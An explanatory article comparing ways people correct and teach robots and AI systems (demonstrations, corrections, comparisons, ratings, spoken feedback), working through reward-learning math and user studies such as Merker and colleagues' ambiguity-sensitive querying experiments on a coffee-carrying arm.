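# Why people prefer different ways of correcting an AI system

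## What forms can correction take, and what does it mean to prefer one?

Many AI systems learn part of what they should do from people. A person watches the system attempt a task and signals what it should have done differently, and a learning algorithm uses that signal to change later behaviour. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models. The person usually compares two outputs and picks the better one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and argues that this kind of comparison gives people a very limited way to convey what they want. Roboticists have tried many other kinds of signal. When a system accepts several kinds, somebody has to decide which to offer, and people disagree about which they like. Most of the evidence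 on that disagreement comes from robot teaching, so the examples here do too.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) introduces a problem with teaching by example, using the case of a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The arm keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to a laptop. The teacher cared about the laptop, but she was also busy keeping the cup level and avoiding collisions, so the distance she kept from the laptop varied from one example to the next. The learning algorithm cannot determine from the examples alone whether she was indifferent or distracted. Laptop distance is then an underspecified feature, an aspect of the task about which the examples so far contain too little information.

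She could correct this in at least five ways. The most thorough is to guide the arm by hand along the whole route, keeping well clear of the laptop. This is a demonstration, which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines as independent of any particular attempt by the robot, so the person starts from scratch.

A correction, by contrast, starts from something the robot has already proposed or begun. The teacher lets the arm start moving, then pushes it sideways as it nears the laptop. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, built a robot that learns from such pushes. In their first user study, ten people pushed an arm away from a laptop, down towards a table, or back to an angle that would keep a cup from spilling. Under a conventional controller, the arm yields to the push but returns to its old path when the person lets go. The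 learning robot treated each push as evidence of what the person wanted and replanned the rest of the motion. Pushes are imprecise, though. Someone who presses the arm down towards the table may tilt the cup by accident, and the algorithm has to infer which change the person meant.

The teacher could also judge the arm's movements without touching it. She might watch two attempts and choose the better one, which is a comparison, or watch one and give it a thumbs-up or a mark out of five, which is a rating. Neither requires her to be good at moving a robot arm, but neither gives the robot a path it had not already found. A further difficulty with ratings is that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, a finding that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) takes from earlier experiments. The same path may earn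 a thumbs-up on Monday and a thumbs-down on Friday, when the teacher has come to expect more.

Lastly, she could say "stay further from the laptop". *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, classes this as descriptive feedback because it concerns a feature of the task rather than a single attempt. A sentence states directly what she wants changed, and it should still hold when the laptop moves. But it doesn't specify how far is far enough, and a robot that takes it literally can do the wrong thing. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", which a robot satisfies perfectly by never moving. To interpret that instruction sensibly, the algorithm has to consider what else the speaker could have said, since a speaker who wanted the robot to stay still would have told it to.

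### What the system asks and what the person gives back

All five of these are response formats, which describe what the person gives. The request format is what the system says or shows beforehand. The robot might simply ask for help, carry out the path it currently rates best (which researchers call a rollout), or name the feature it is uncertain about. Any of these requests could precede a demonstration, and a rollout could also precede a rating or a correction.

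Studies that vary the robot's request are easy to mistake for studies that vary the person's response. Merker and colleagues varied the request in three ways, but participants always responded by guiding the arm by hand. The researchers take participants' comments to suggest that "no single feedback modality works for all users", but the participants disagreed about how the robot should make its request. The experiment didn't let them respond with a push, so we don't know whether those who liked seeing the rollout first would have wanted to. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons did vary the response in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. Their participants steered a simulated lunar lander, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a recorded flight, chose the better of two flights, or marked the best stretch of one.

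The response and the request can't be fully separated, because some types of response determine part of what the request must include. A comparison requires showing the person two attempts, a rating requires one, and a demonstration requires none. Koppol and colleagues count the actions in a query that a person must process before answering. So participants who dislike comparisons in such a study may dislike choosing, or they may dislike sitting through two videos.

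In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that a person volunteers from feedback that the system requests, and they point out that the difference changes what silence means. If the teacher can push the arm at any time and leaves it alone, the system may take that as agreement, but it can't infer agreement from her silence between questions if she only ever answers questions.

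### How a path gets a score

To learn from any of these responses, a system needs a way to represent what the person wants. The usual way starts with the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. Raw trajectories are unwieldy. In the simulated version of the cup task, Merker and colleagues describe each one by 21 points along the path, with 109 numbers at every point. Features reduce this to the few quantities that might matter to a person. Their features were the horizontal distances from the robot's hand to the laptop and to a nearby human, the height above the table, and how closely the hand's upward direction matched true vertical, a proxy for how level the coffee is.

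A reward function then turns the features into a single score:

R = θ · φ

φ (phi) is the list of feature values for a trajectory, and θ (theta) is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means to multiply each value by its weight and add up the results. The weight on laptop distance is large if the person cares a lot about the laptop and zero if she doesn't care about it. The designers choose the features or have a language model propose them. The weights come from the person, and the pushing, pointing and choosing are all meant to infer them. Losey and colleagues note that the weights differ between users and can change from task to task, even from day to day.

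Suppose two features matter, both scaled so that 1 is best. Path A scores 0.8 on laptop distance and 0.9 on uprightness. Path B scores 0.3 and 1.0, because it keeps the cup perfectly level but passes very close to the laptop. If the teacher weights both features at 1, path A totals 1.7 and path B totals 1.3, so she should prefer A.

### From scores to choices

People do not always pick the option that serves them best. They get distracted, misjudge a distance or press the wrong button. The standard way to allow for this is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

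P(choice) ∝ exp(β × R)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so dividing the expression by its sum over all the options gives a probability. The consistency parameter, β (beta), is zero when the person chooses at random. As it grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by deriving it for a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average, with as few further assumptions as possible. A lower standard for "good enough" gives a lower β.

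The probability that the teacher picks path A depends only on β and the difference in reward between the two paths, which is 0.4. With β = 5, the probability is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or about 88%. With β = 1, it falls to 60%. With β = 0, it is 50% for any two paths.

The system reasons in the other direction, from the teacher's choice to her weights. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that she weights both features at 1 or that she cares only about the cup and gives the laptop a weight of zero. In the second case B is better by 0.1, so with β = 5 she would pick A only about 38% of the time. When she does pick A, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she cares about the laptop from 50% to 70%. If her finger slips and she picks B, the probability drops to 16%. A system that assumed β = 20 would treat the same slip as near-proof that the laptop is irrelevant, lowering the probability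 to about 0.04%. At β = 0 the system would learn nothing from either pick.

Comparisons fit this model most naturally, but Jeon and colleagues show how to treat the other response formats as choices too. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have traced, a correction is a choice among all the pushes she could have given, and a sentence is a choice among the things she might have said. A large set of options is useful because one response rules out many alternatives at once. But nobody lists the alternatives, so the system has to guess what they were, and it can guess wrong.

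Beta may differ between formats, even for one person. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that earlier work mostly gave all formats a single fixed value, though demonstrating a task may be much harder than answering a comparison. That is plausible for a heavy arm with seven joints, but less obvious for simpler controls. The participants of Koppol and colleagues, who had only a few keys to press, felt more confident in their own lander flights than in their choices between two recorded ones. Confidence is not the same as consistency, but the result is a reason to test which format people find easy rather than assume it.

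### Four things a study can measure

When a paper reports that people "preferred" a format, it may be reporting any of several measurements.

The most direct measure is stated preference, in which researchers ask people which format they liked best, usually after they have tried them all. Merker and colleagues used a single forced choice at the end of the session. Koppol and colleagues had each participant rank four response formats from first to last and combined the rankings using a Condorcet method, which compares the options in pairs. In both cases, people answer from memory, and their answers depend on what the alternatives were.

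Actual use is the form of correction people choose when several are available. Measuring it requires a system that offers a choice, which most experiments do not, because they assign the format. Metz and colleagues caution in their 2024 framework that confounding factors can distort actual use, even though it looks like stronger evidence than what people say they prefer. A button may be closer to hand, or the person may have practised with it first. Jeon and colleagues add that a choice of format can be informative about the task. A person who switches a robot off when she could have nudged it has implied that a nudge would not have been enough. Her choice then reflects how badly the robot was doing as well as any preference for switching it off.

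Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure felt effort. On the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX, 1988), people rate six aspects of workload, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. The System Usability Scale (SUS, 1996) concerns the tool more than the task. People rate their agreement with ten statements about how easy a system is to use, and their answers are converted into a score from 0 to 100. Studies sometimes use only part of a scale. To spare their participants, Koppol and colleagues used one NASA-TLX question and three SUS statements and analysed each separately, so their results can't be converted into standard scores. They also timed how fast participants reacted to a circle that turned pink while they worked, on the assumption that people react more slowly when their minds are busy. The two kinds of measure disagreed in an image-captioning task, where people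 rated marking the relevant part of a picture as the most demanding format but reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suspect that the slow pace of marking left more time to watch for the circle, which is a reason to be wary of the timing measure as well.

The last measurement is how well the system learns. A common measure is regret, the reward the person loses because the robot follows its learned path instead of the ideal one. If A is the ideal path and the robot takes B, the regret is 0.4. Calculating regret requires knowing the person's true weights, which nobody can observe directly. Losey and colleagues therefore chose the objective themselves and showed participants the motion they were supposed to teach. This makes the score exact, but it measures how well people convey a goal that somebody else gave them.

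There is no reason to expect these four to agree. A participant can rate what she notices, such as sore arms, a confusing screen, or a robot that seems to understand her, but she cannot see the weights that the algorithm inferred. Those weights also depend on assumptions she did not choose, such as the value of beta, which in the example above determined whether the algorithm learned anything from her pick. In the study by Losey and colleagues, participants used less force and spent less time on the robot that learned, and rated it far higher for understanding what they wanted. Yet they found it no easier to anticipate than the robot that ignored them (4.7 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). A teacher who cares most about predictability could reasonably choose the worse learner. Effort does not determine what people like either. In the lander task, participants found choosing between two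 flights harder than giving one flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but still ranked choosing higher. In the 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, the request that led to the best learning was no less tiring than the others and did not win a majority of the votes.

Stating a preference is also a choice, and it is noisy too. Suppose twelve people have identical tastes and all find one format slightly better than another, by the same 0.4 that separated the two paths. If their beta is 1, about seven of them will vote for the better format and five for the other, which would look like a difference in temperament. To tell noise from a real difference, a researcher would have to ask the same people more than once.

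## What happened when twelve people taught a robot in three ways?

The 2026 study by Merker and colleagues had twelve participants, who each voted once, so the vote is weak evidence. But the same people also rated how hard they had worked, and the researchers could score what the robot learned from each of them. Researchers rarely have all three measurements from one group, and here the three results differed.

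The last of the study's three hypotheses concerned preference. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mainly wanted to test a method for identifying which aspects of a task a teacher has neglected and then asking her about them.

### Why neglect looks like indifference

The noisily rational model usually has a single β for the whole person. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature:

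P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each β now measures how reliably her demonstrations reflect the weight θ she gives to one feature. She may care a lot about the laptop and still have a β near zero for it, because the cup took all her attention or because the arm was hard to steer. β can also be near zero if the laptop always sits at the far edge of the table, because then no demonstration will show how to treat it.

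In the earlier example, path A kept further from the laptop, path B kept the cup slightly more level, and a teacher who cared equally about both picked A 88% of the time. If she focuses so completely on the cup that her β for laptop distance drops to 0, the laptop term disappears and B leads by 0.1 on uprightness. She then picks A only about 38% of the time, the same as the teacher who gave the laptop a weight of zero. Because β and θ appear only as a product, a zero in either produces the same behaviour, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish the two teachers.

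An algorithm that assumes β = 5 for every feature tends to underestimate the probability that the distracted teacher cares about the laptop. She picks B 62% of the time, and one such pick cuts that probability from 50% to 16%, as the slip of the finger did earlier. If the algorithm used her true β of zero for the laptop, the probability would correctly stay at 50%, because her choice contained no information about the laptop.

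### From uneven demonstrations to a question

Merker and colleagues call their method Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ). It starts by calculating how much each feature varies across the teacher's first demonstrations. If she held the cup at nearly the same angle every time, she was probably paying attention to the angle. If her distance from the laptop varied widely, she probably wasn't paying attention to the distance, either because she was distracted or because she didn't care about it.

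The threshold for high variance depends on the feature and the room, so the researchers used simulation to build a reference for each feature. Each of the four features could be attended to or neglected, which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, they generated 20 demonstrations from a simulated teacher with a β of 80 on the attended features and zero on the others. They then drew ten of the 20 and recorded the variance of each feature, repeating this 500 times. This gave each feature two distributions of variance, one for when the teacher attends to it and one for when she doesn't.

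The algorithm then uses Bayesian model selection. It treats every subset of the features as a hypothesis about what the teacher neglected and calculates how probable the observed variances would be under each. Suppose the spread in laptop distance is six times as likely under neglect as under attention, while the spread in cup angle is five times as likely under attention. If all subsets were equally probable to begin with, it is now six times as probable that she neglected only the laptop as that she neglected nothing, and five times as probable as that she neglected both. The algorithm picks the most probable subset. The calculation assumes that the features are independent given which ones the teacher attended to. The researchers acknowledge that this is often false. On a small table, for example, moving the arm away from the laptop may mean moving it towards a person.

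Features that don't matter to anybody also vary widely, and a robot that asked about all of them would waste the teacher's time. Each extra feature also doubles the number of hypotheses. To narrow the list, the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge from a description of the task whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. This works for the apple and the fork on the table, but if a teacher had an unusual concern, the robot would never ask her about it.

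The robot then uses a fixed template to tell her what it is unsure about, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. If the laptop matters to her, her new paths should show how, and otherwise they should keep varying.

The last step combines the old and new demonstrations. The algorithm looks for the one set of weights θ that makes both batches most probable, but it uses a different list of β values for each:

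maximise Σ log P(path | θ, β_initial) over the initial batch + Σ log P(path | θ, β_new) over the new batch

For the initial batch, β is low for the laptop and high for everything else. For the new batch, β is high for the laptop and low for everything else, because the robot has just directed the teacher's attention to the laptop. The researchers chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated teachers.

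A third path shows why the second list matters. Path C scores higher than A on distance from the laptop (0.9 against 0.8) but much lower on keeping the cup upright (0.4 against 0.9). A teacher who normally cares about both features would pick C over A about 12% of the time. If the robot has just asked her to concentrate on the laptop, and her β for the cup has dropped to zero, she would pick C 62% of the time. Suppose the algorithm starts with a 50% probability that she cares about the cup. If it assumes β = 5 for both features, one choice of C lowers that probability to 16%. With the correct β values, the probability stays at 50%. Her choice could therefore teach the robot to spill coffee if the algorithm wrongly assumes she was paying attention to the cup.

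### Tests on simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues first tried ASQ on simulated teachers in the coffee task. They generated 50,000 paths for a seven-jointed arm and had each teacher give ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the four features. Each teacher then gave up to five more, attending only to the features the robot had asked about. To score a learned reward function, the researchers averaged the true reward of the 20 paths it rated highest in a held-out set and normalised the result by the range of true rewards in that set.

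ASQ beat two strategies that asked about randomly chosen features, no matter which single feature the teacher had ignored. It also came close to an oracle that always knew the right feature. When the teacher had ignored two features, ASQ still had an advantage, but its size depended on which two. ASQ also worked with the four irrelevant objects on the table once the language model had filtered them out.

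Height above the table was a partial exception. The robot still learned well from the demonstrations of teachers who ignored it, probably because paths that do well on the other three features often stay low too. An underspecified feature can therefore be harmless, and the variance calculation cannot identify these cases.

The simulated teachers followed the same equation that the learning algorithm assumes, so when the robot asked one about the laptop, her β for everything else went to zero. The researchers consider this conservative, because a real person would probably keep some attention on the cup. But a real person can also misunderstand the question, which the simulated teachers never did.

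### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues ran the user study with a real robot arm, a Franka Emika FR3, at a similar table. Six women and six men took part. Their average age was 28.5, and they rated their experience of operating robots at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, so most were not complete novices. The researchers told them that the robot was learning to carry a mug and was "bad at this task", and gave them four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics and stay away from people.

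Every participant worked with all three types of request. In the Unguided condition, the robot only asked to see how to move the mug to the edge of the table. In the Rollout condition, the robot first showed how it would do the task by carrying out the path it currently rated best, then asked for a demonstration. In the Explanation condition, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked for a demonstration that focused on it. An experimenter read the robot's lines aloud in all three conditions.

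The three conditions differed only in the request. In each, the participant responded by guiding the arm by hand to one of eight marked positions, so the results cannot show whether people prefer demonstrations to other ways of responding.

In each condition, participants first practiced with the angle of the cup as the neglected feature. They then completed two tasks, the first with distance to a person as the neglected feature and the second with distance to the laptop. The twelve participants each gave three demonstrations per task in all three conditions, for a total of 216 demonstrations across the two tasks.

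The researchers assigned two participants to each of the six possible orders of the conditions, so that practice and tiredness would not favour one request. But the neglected features were the same in every condition. A participant who started with Explanation already knew that the robot was unsure about people and laptops, and could have used this when the robot later asked for help without saying why. Any such carry-over would make the three requests look more alike than they are.

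The study also left half of the method untested. The initial demonstrations were a fixed set instead of the participants' own, and the explanation always named the right feature by design. This let the researchers study how people respond to a correct explanation without interference from detection errors. But the study did not test whether the variance calculation could identify what a real teacher had neglected, and no participant dealt with a robot that asked about the wrong thing. The study also could not test whether the method recognises real indifference, because participants were told to care about all four objectives.

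### What the robot learned

For each participant, condition and task, Merker and colleagues trained a reward function on the fixed initial set plus the three new demonstrations, then measured the change in normalised reward. The table gives the average change for each of the three requests.

| Measure | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
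| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only Explanation improved what the robot had learned, and the improvement was small, about two hundredths of the range between the best and worst paths. Surprisingly, Unguided and Rollout left the robot slightly worse than before, even though people were trying to help. Explanation's advantage over each of the other two was statistically significant (p < .001), while Unguided and Rollout were practically identical (p = .966).

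But the Explanation condition had two advantages. Participants heard which feature was the problem, and the algorithm used separate β values for the two batches of demonstrations, while in the other two conditions it treated all demonstrations alike. The researchers made this distinction because, in their view, only an explanation gives the robot a reason to assume what the person paid attention to.

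They also tried to separate the two advantages. When they retrained on the Explanation demonstrations without the special weighting, the average change fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences still favoured Explanation but were no longer significant (p was at least .183 in every comparison). So there is little evidence that an explanation improved the demonstrations themselves. Much of the gain came from telling the algorithm what the demonstrations were about.

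An explanation is a sensible source of that knowledge. Merker and colleagues asked participants what they had emphasised in each task. After an explanation, participants reported emphasising the named feature in 23 of 24 cases, and in 12 of those they reported emphasising nothing else. After a rollout, they missed the neglected feature entirely in 9 of 24 cases, compared with 4 of 24 when the robot had given no information. The counts are small, but a person who watches one imperfect path may well focus on the wrong flaw.

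Still, some of the gain might be available without an explanation from the person. The weighting discounts what her new demonstrations imply about the cup, which makes sense only if she was concentrating on the laptop. But it also discounts what her initial demonstrations implied about the laptop, which requires only that she neglected the laptop earlier. ASQ establishes that neglect before it asks her anything.

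A follow-up by the same researchers supports this, at least when people give comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had another twelve people choose between pairs of simulated paths, ten pairs per task. The study independently varied whether the algorithm discarded what the initial demonstrations implied about the neglected feature before choosing its questions, and whether participants were told which feature to focus on. Discarding the misleading information improved the learned reward even when participants weren't told the feature (p = .003). Only telling them the feature helped about as much, and doing both helped most.

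The follow-up does not show how much better people's answers become, though. As in the first study, an explanation also changes the algorithm, which from then on assumes that the person's choice depends only on the named feature. Merker and colleagues retrained on the same answers without that assumption in the first study, but not in the follow-up.

### What people did with the explanation

The 216 demonstrations help explain why the weighting mattered so much. Average scores on the feature that the robot named differed little between the three conditions. In the task about the person, participants averaged 0.418 for distance after an explanation, 0.412 without guidance and 0.393 after a rollout. For the laptop, the averages were 0.380, 0.378 and 0.360, in the same order.

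The participants did differ more from one another in Explanation than in Unguided or Rollout. The standard deviation for distance to the person was 0.022 in Unguided, 0.031 in Rollout and 0.099 in Explanation. For distance to the laptop, it was 0.062, 0.109 and 0.137.

Merker and colleagues trace this to the wording of the request. If a robot is uncertain about "distance to the laptop", its request can reasonably be read in two ways. Some participants thought it was asking to see a safe working distance, and they brought the arm closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions. Others thought it was asking how to keep away, and they moved the arm as far from the laptop as they could.

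The scoring favoured participants who taught the robot to keep far from the laptop. The researchers' true reward function gave all four features equal weight, and it rose steadily with distance from the laptop. A reward function of this kind can express "further is better" but not "about this far", so a participant who carefully showed a sensible working distance was teaching something the robot could not represent. The researchers suggest that future versions pair the name of the feature with a visualisation of the intended behaviour, which might resolve the ambiguity in the request but would not remove the limits of the reward function.

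After an explanation, participants' behaviour also varied more on the features the robot had not named. In the task about the person, the standard deviation for laptop distance was 3.36 times that in Unguided and 2.76 times that in Rollout, and the spread in cup angle was about 1.8 times that in either. In the laptop task, the spread in cup angle was about twice that in Unguided and 1.5 times that in Rollout. Participants were following the experimenter's instruction to focus only on what the robot did not understand.

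This is the same problem as in path C, but with a physical robot. An algorithm with a single β for all features would treat looser handling of the cup as evidence that people cared less about coffee. That is probably why the Explanation demonstrations made the robot slightly worse when the researchers removed the weighting. Asking for narrow corrections may also have a drawback, because a simpler robot that copied such demonstrations directly, instead of inferring weights from them, would copy the careless parts too.

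ASQ treats wide variation in a feature as a sign that the teacher neglected it. The figures above do not contradict this, because they compare participants with one another, whereas ASQ looks for variation within one teacher's demonstrations. But if a robot pooled demonstrations from several people, the feature it had just asked about could look like one that nobody had attended to.

### How hard it felt

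The results did not support the second hypothesis, that explanations would reduce workload by giving the teacher less to think about. The NASA-TLX averages were within three points of one another on a 100-point scale (p = .480), and neither the six individual ratings nor the time per demonstration differed significantly. Merker and colleagues point out that participants guided the same arm through the same motion whichever request came first, so the physical work was the same.

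Their paper is inconsistent about the small differences in workload. In the main text, Explanation has the lowest average workload and Rollout the highest, but the appendix describes a trend towards lower workload in Rollout, mostly in the ratings of effort and perceived failure. The follow-up also gives 24.2 as the first study's average for Explanation, where the original paper has 25.6. These discrepancies don't change the main finding, because each average has a standard error of 3.7, but the study gives no basis for claiming that one request felt easier than another.

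Explaining what to look for may well make the thinking easier, but the physical effort of guiding the arm may have hidden this effect in the first study. In the follow-up, where participants only had to click on the better of two paths, an explanation lowered the average workload from about 25 to about 17 (p = .002). Participants there rated physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 among the people who had guided the arm after an explanation in the first study.

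### The vote

Merker and colleagues had predicted that Explanation would get the most votes at the end of the session. Five people chose it, five chose Rollout and two chose Unguided, which does not differ significantly from an even split (p = .616).

This is not evidence that preferences are evenly split. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of population shares that are reasonably compatible with a count. It runs from about 15% to 72% for five people out of twelve, and from about 2% to 48% for two out of twelve. Explanation or Rollout could therefore be the favourite of a large majority or of about one person in six, and even Unguided could be the choice of nearly half. With so few people, the test had little chance of finding a moderate favourite. If eight participants had chosen Explanation and two had chosen each of the others, the p-value would still have been about .07.

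Participants also voted without knowing which request had worked, because the session included no explicit feedback on performance. Those who liked Rollout had no score showing that demonstrations after a rollout had, on average, made the robot slightly worse.

The follow-up, in which twelve participants ranked four versions of the comparison task, also found no significant preference (p = .231). The two versions with an explanation had better average ranks (2.08 and 2.17, where 1 is best) than the two without (2.75 and 3.00). This is the direction the researchers expected, but the result comes from another small group answering a different kind of request.

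Neither study asked participants for their overall preference twice, so both results could be noise. The reasons participants gave are more distinctive than the counts. In the first study, people who chose Rollout tended to want a concrete path to repair, people who chose Explanation wanted to know where to direct their effort, and the two who chose Unguided mentioned familiarity with the task and the freedom to demonstrate it naturally.

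## Why do some favour an explanation, others the robot's own path, others no guidance?

Each of those reasons contains a claim about how a request affects the person who hears it. A participant who liked Explanation because it showed where to direct effort was claiming that it narrows attention, and other experiments can test that claim even if the vote was noisy. Merker and colleagues quote five of their twelve participants, which is too few to show how common a reason is, but the quotations do suggest which effects to look for.

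### Attention to one feature

P4 preferred Explanation and liked having "specific direction about where to target the efforts of my demonstration". P8 found it easier to focus after hearing exactly what the robot was unsure of, instead of "trying to do several things at once". The task had four objectives, and the explanation let people concentrate on one.

The evidence supports half of this account. Attention did narrow, as participants nearly always reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, and they handled the others more loosely. But average workload hardly changed. Merker and colleagues had expected that concentrating on one objective would take less physical effort than meeting all four, and that people who had to infer the problem from a single rollout would feel less successful. Neither effect was significant, and participants' comments did not explain the slight trend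 in Rollout's favour.

Guiding the arm took about the same physical effort in every condition, which may have hidden a mental benefit. The instructions may also have made direction seem more valuable than it would outside the study, for example to someone teaching a robot at home. The experimenter asked everyone for "the most specific demonstration" they could give, focused on what the robot didn't understand, and in Unguided the robot gave no clue what that was. Part of P8's relief may have come from finally being able to do what the experimenter had asked.

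A named feature might also appeal because it makes the robot seem clever. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, first studied what people ask when they are learning. Twelve people watched videos of four tabletop tasks and could question the experimenter before and during their own attempts. They asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were about a feature of the task, 14% were requests for a verdict on an action and 4% were requests for a demonstration. In a second experiment, people taught a humanoid robot that used all three kinds of question. They thought the questions about features were the smartest (72% of them did, according to a release from Georgia Tech, the researchers' university), but found it easiest to answer when the robot performed a motion and asked whether it was right. A question can therefore impress a teacher without being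 the easiest to answer, which would fit Explanation's five votes and unremarkable workload, although neither P4 nor P8 is quoted as mentioning the robot's intelligence.

### A path to repair

P6 preferred Rollout because it felt easier to teach by giving the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". For P7, "seeing the path the robot thought was best" made flaws easier to identify and correct. On this account, a rollout gives the teacher a draft to edit. She has to find the flaw and then change the path enough to remove it, and she could be good at only one of these.

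The best evidence that seeing the robot's paths helps people find the flaw comes from *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024). In this study, 26 staff and students at Monash University taught a simulated robot to cross a grid. The robot was supposed to reach a preferred goal if it could do so within a limited number of moves, and a second goal otherwise. Participants steered the robot, which had a 20% chance of slipping sideways at each move. After every five demonstrations, the system learned a reward function and displayed a performance score, the percentage of squares from which the robot would now reach a goal.

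One group then watched five paths the robot would take from different squares. The system chose them so that successes and failures appeared in roughly their true proportions, rounding up the number of failures. The other group saw such paths only after they finished teaching. The task ended when the score passed 95% or after ten rounds, though participants could continue if they wished.

Everyone who saw the paths while teaching got the robot to 100%. In the other group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of them never reached 100%. The group that saw the paths also needed significantly fewer demonstrations. To measure understanding, Gu and colleagues asked participants to predict the robot's next move from five random squares and the goal, if any, it would reach from five more. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of five.

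| Prediction | Saw paths while teaching | Saw paths only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Next move, at the end | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| Goal, after the first round | 3.30 | 1.90 |
| Goal, at the end | 4.80 | 3.90 |

All four differences were significant, although a data-processing error removed six people from the goal figures. The participants' comments fit P7's account. One person who was shown only the score "saw no change" in it and gave up. Another, who had seen the paths, realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side" and knew where to demonstrate next.

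On the coffee table, by contrast, people who had seen a rollout often missed the neglected feature. The flaws there were harder to see than a robot's failure to reach its goal, because an arm that passes a little too close to a laptop still delivers the mug. Participants in the grid study also saw five paths at a time, from different starting points, and could check in the next round whether their teaching had worked. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier experiments by Sena and Howard, which found that showing people the robot's paths improved their teaching only if the paths showed how far the robot had generalised. Paths from places the teacher had already covered, or had picked herself, made no significant difference. A single rollout of the path the robot rates best may be just as uninformative.

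People's expectations of the robot also affect how they judge what they see. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it tried to place coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan that succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the rest.

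People trusted the weak robot too much and the capable one too little, the reverse of what the researchers expected. They failed to correct 11% of the weak robot's errors, compared with 3% of the capable robot's. They also unnecessarily corrected 10% of the attempts that the capable robot would have completed successfully, and 2% of those that the weak one would have. Exaggerating the arm's motion to make its goal obvious earlier did not significantly improve people's judgement. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. In the coffee study, the experimenter introduced the robot as "bad at this task", which may have encouraged the same leniency in Rollout. But nobody has tested whether people who hesitate to interrupt a weak robot also overlook its flaws when choosing what to demonstrate.

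### What a small repair tells the robot

P6's "smallest perturbation" is a problem for the algorithm because a person who repairs a path improves it but may still leave it far from the path she would have chosen. Wang and colleagues also found a weak positive correlation between the physical effort of a correction and its precision, so easier corrections tended to be slightly less precise.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) reanalysed 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm doing pick-and-place tasks. They designed a method that doesn't treat a correction as ideal and infers only that the person preferred the corrected motion to the rest of the robot's plan. The method also uses the moments before the person stepped in, on the assumption that she thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse.

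How people corrected the arm was particularly useful for inferring where they wanted the object to go. The moments before they corrected it were better for predicting when they would step in. A model that combined the two did well at both tasks and worked about as well for people whose corrections it had not trained on. The researchers did not use the results to control a robot, so they did not test whether the method would reduce the need for further corrections. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that the timing of a correction, combined with its initial direction, helps a robot guess the intended goal early. Timing added little information about the precise constraints on that goal.

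In the earlier example of the cup and the laptop, the same correction can raise or lower the estimated probability that the teacher cares about the laptop, depending on which path the algorithm compares it with. Suppose the robot shows her path B, which scores 0.3 on laptop distance and 1.0 on uprightness. She repairs it as little as she can and produces path D, which scores 0.5 and 1.0. If the algorithm treats D as a repair and compares it with B, the probability rises from 50% to 59% (with β = 5). If it treats D as a fresh demonstration and compares it with path A, which scores 0.8 and 0.9, the probability falls to 30%.

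In the coffee study, the algorithm treated every demonstration as if it were made from scratch, even after a rollout. If many participants thought like P6, this could help explain why Rollout failed to improve the robot. Participants kept less distance from the person and the laptop after a rollout than in the other conditions, as one would expect if they were making small repairs to a poor path. But the differences were small, and Merker and colleagues do not report how closely people followed the path they had just seen.

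### Turning a named gap into a movement

P11 preferred Unguided because it allowed the "easiest demonstrations". Knowing what the robot was confused about meant having to "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction. Without guidance, a person can simply carry the mug, but when the robot names a feature such as "distance to the laptop", she has to translate those words into a movement that would be informative about it.

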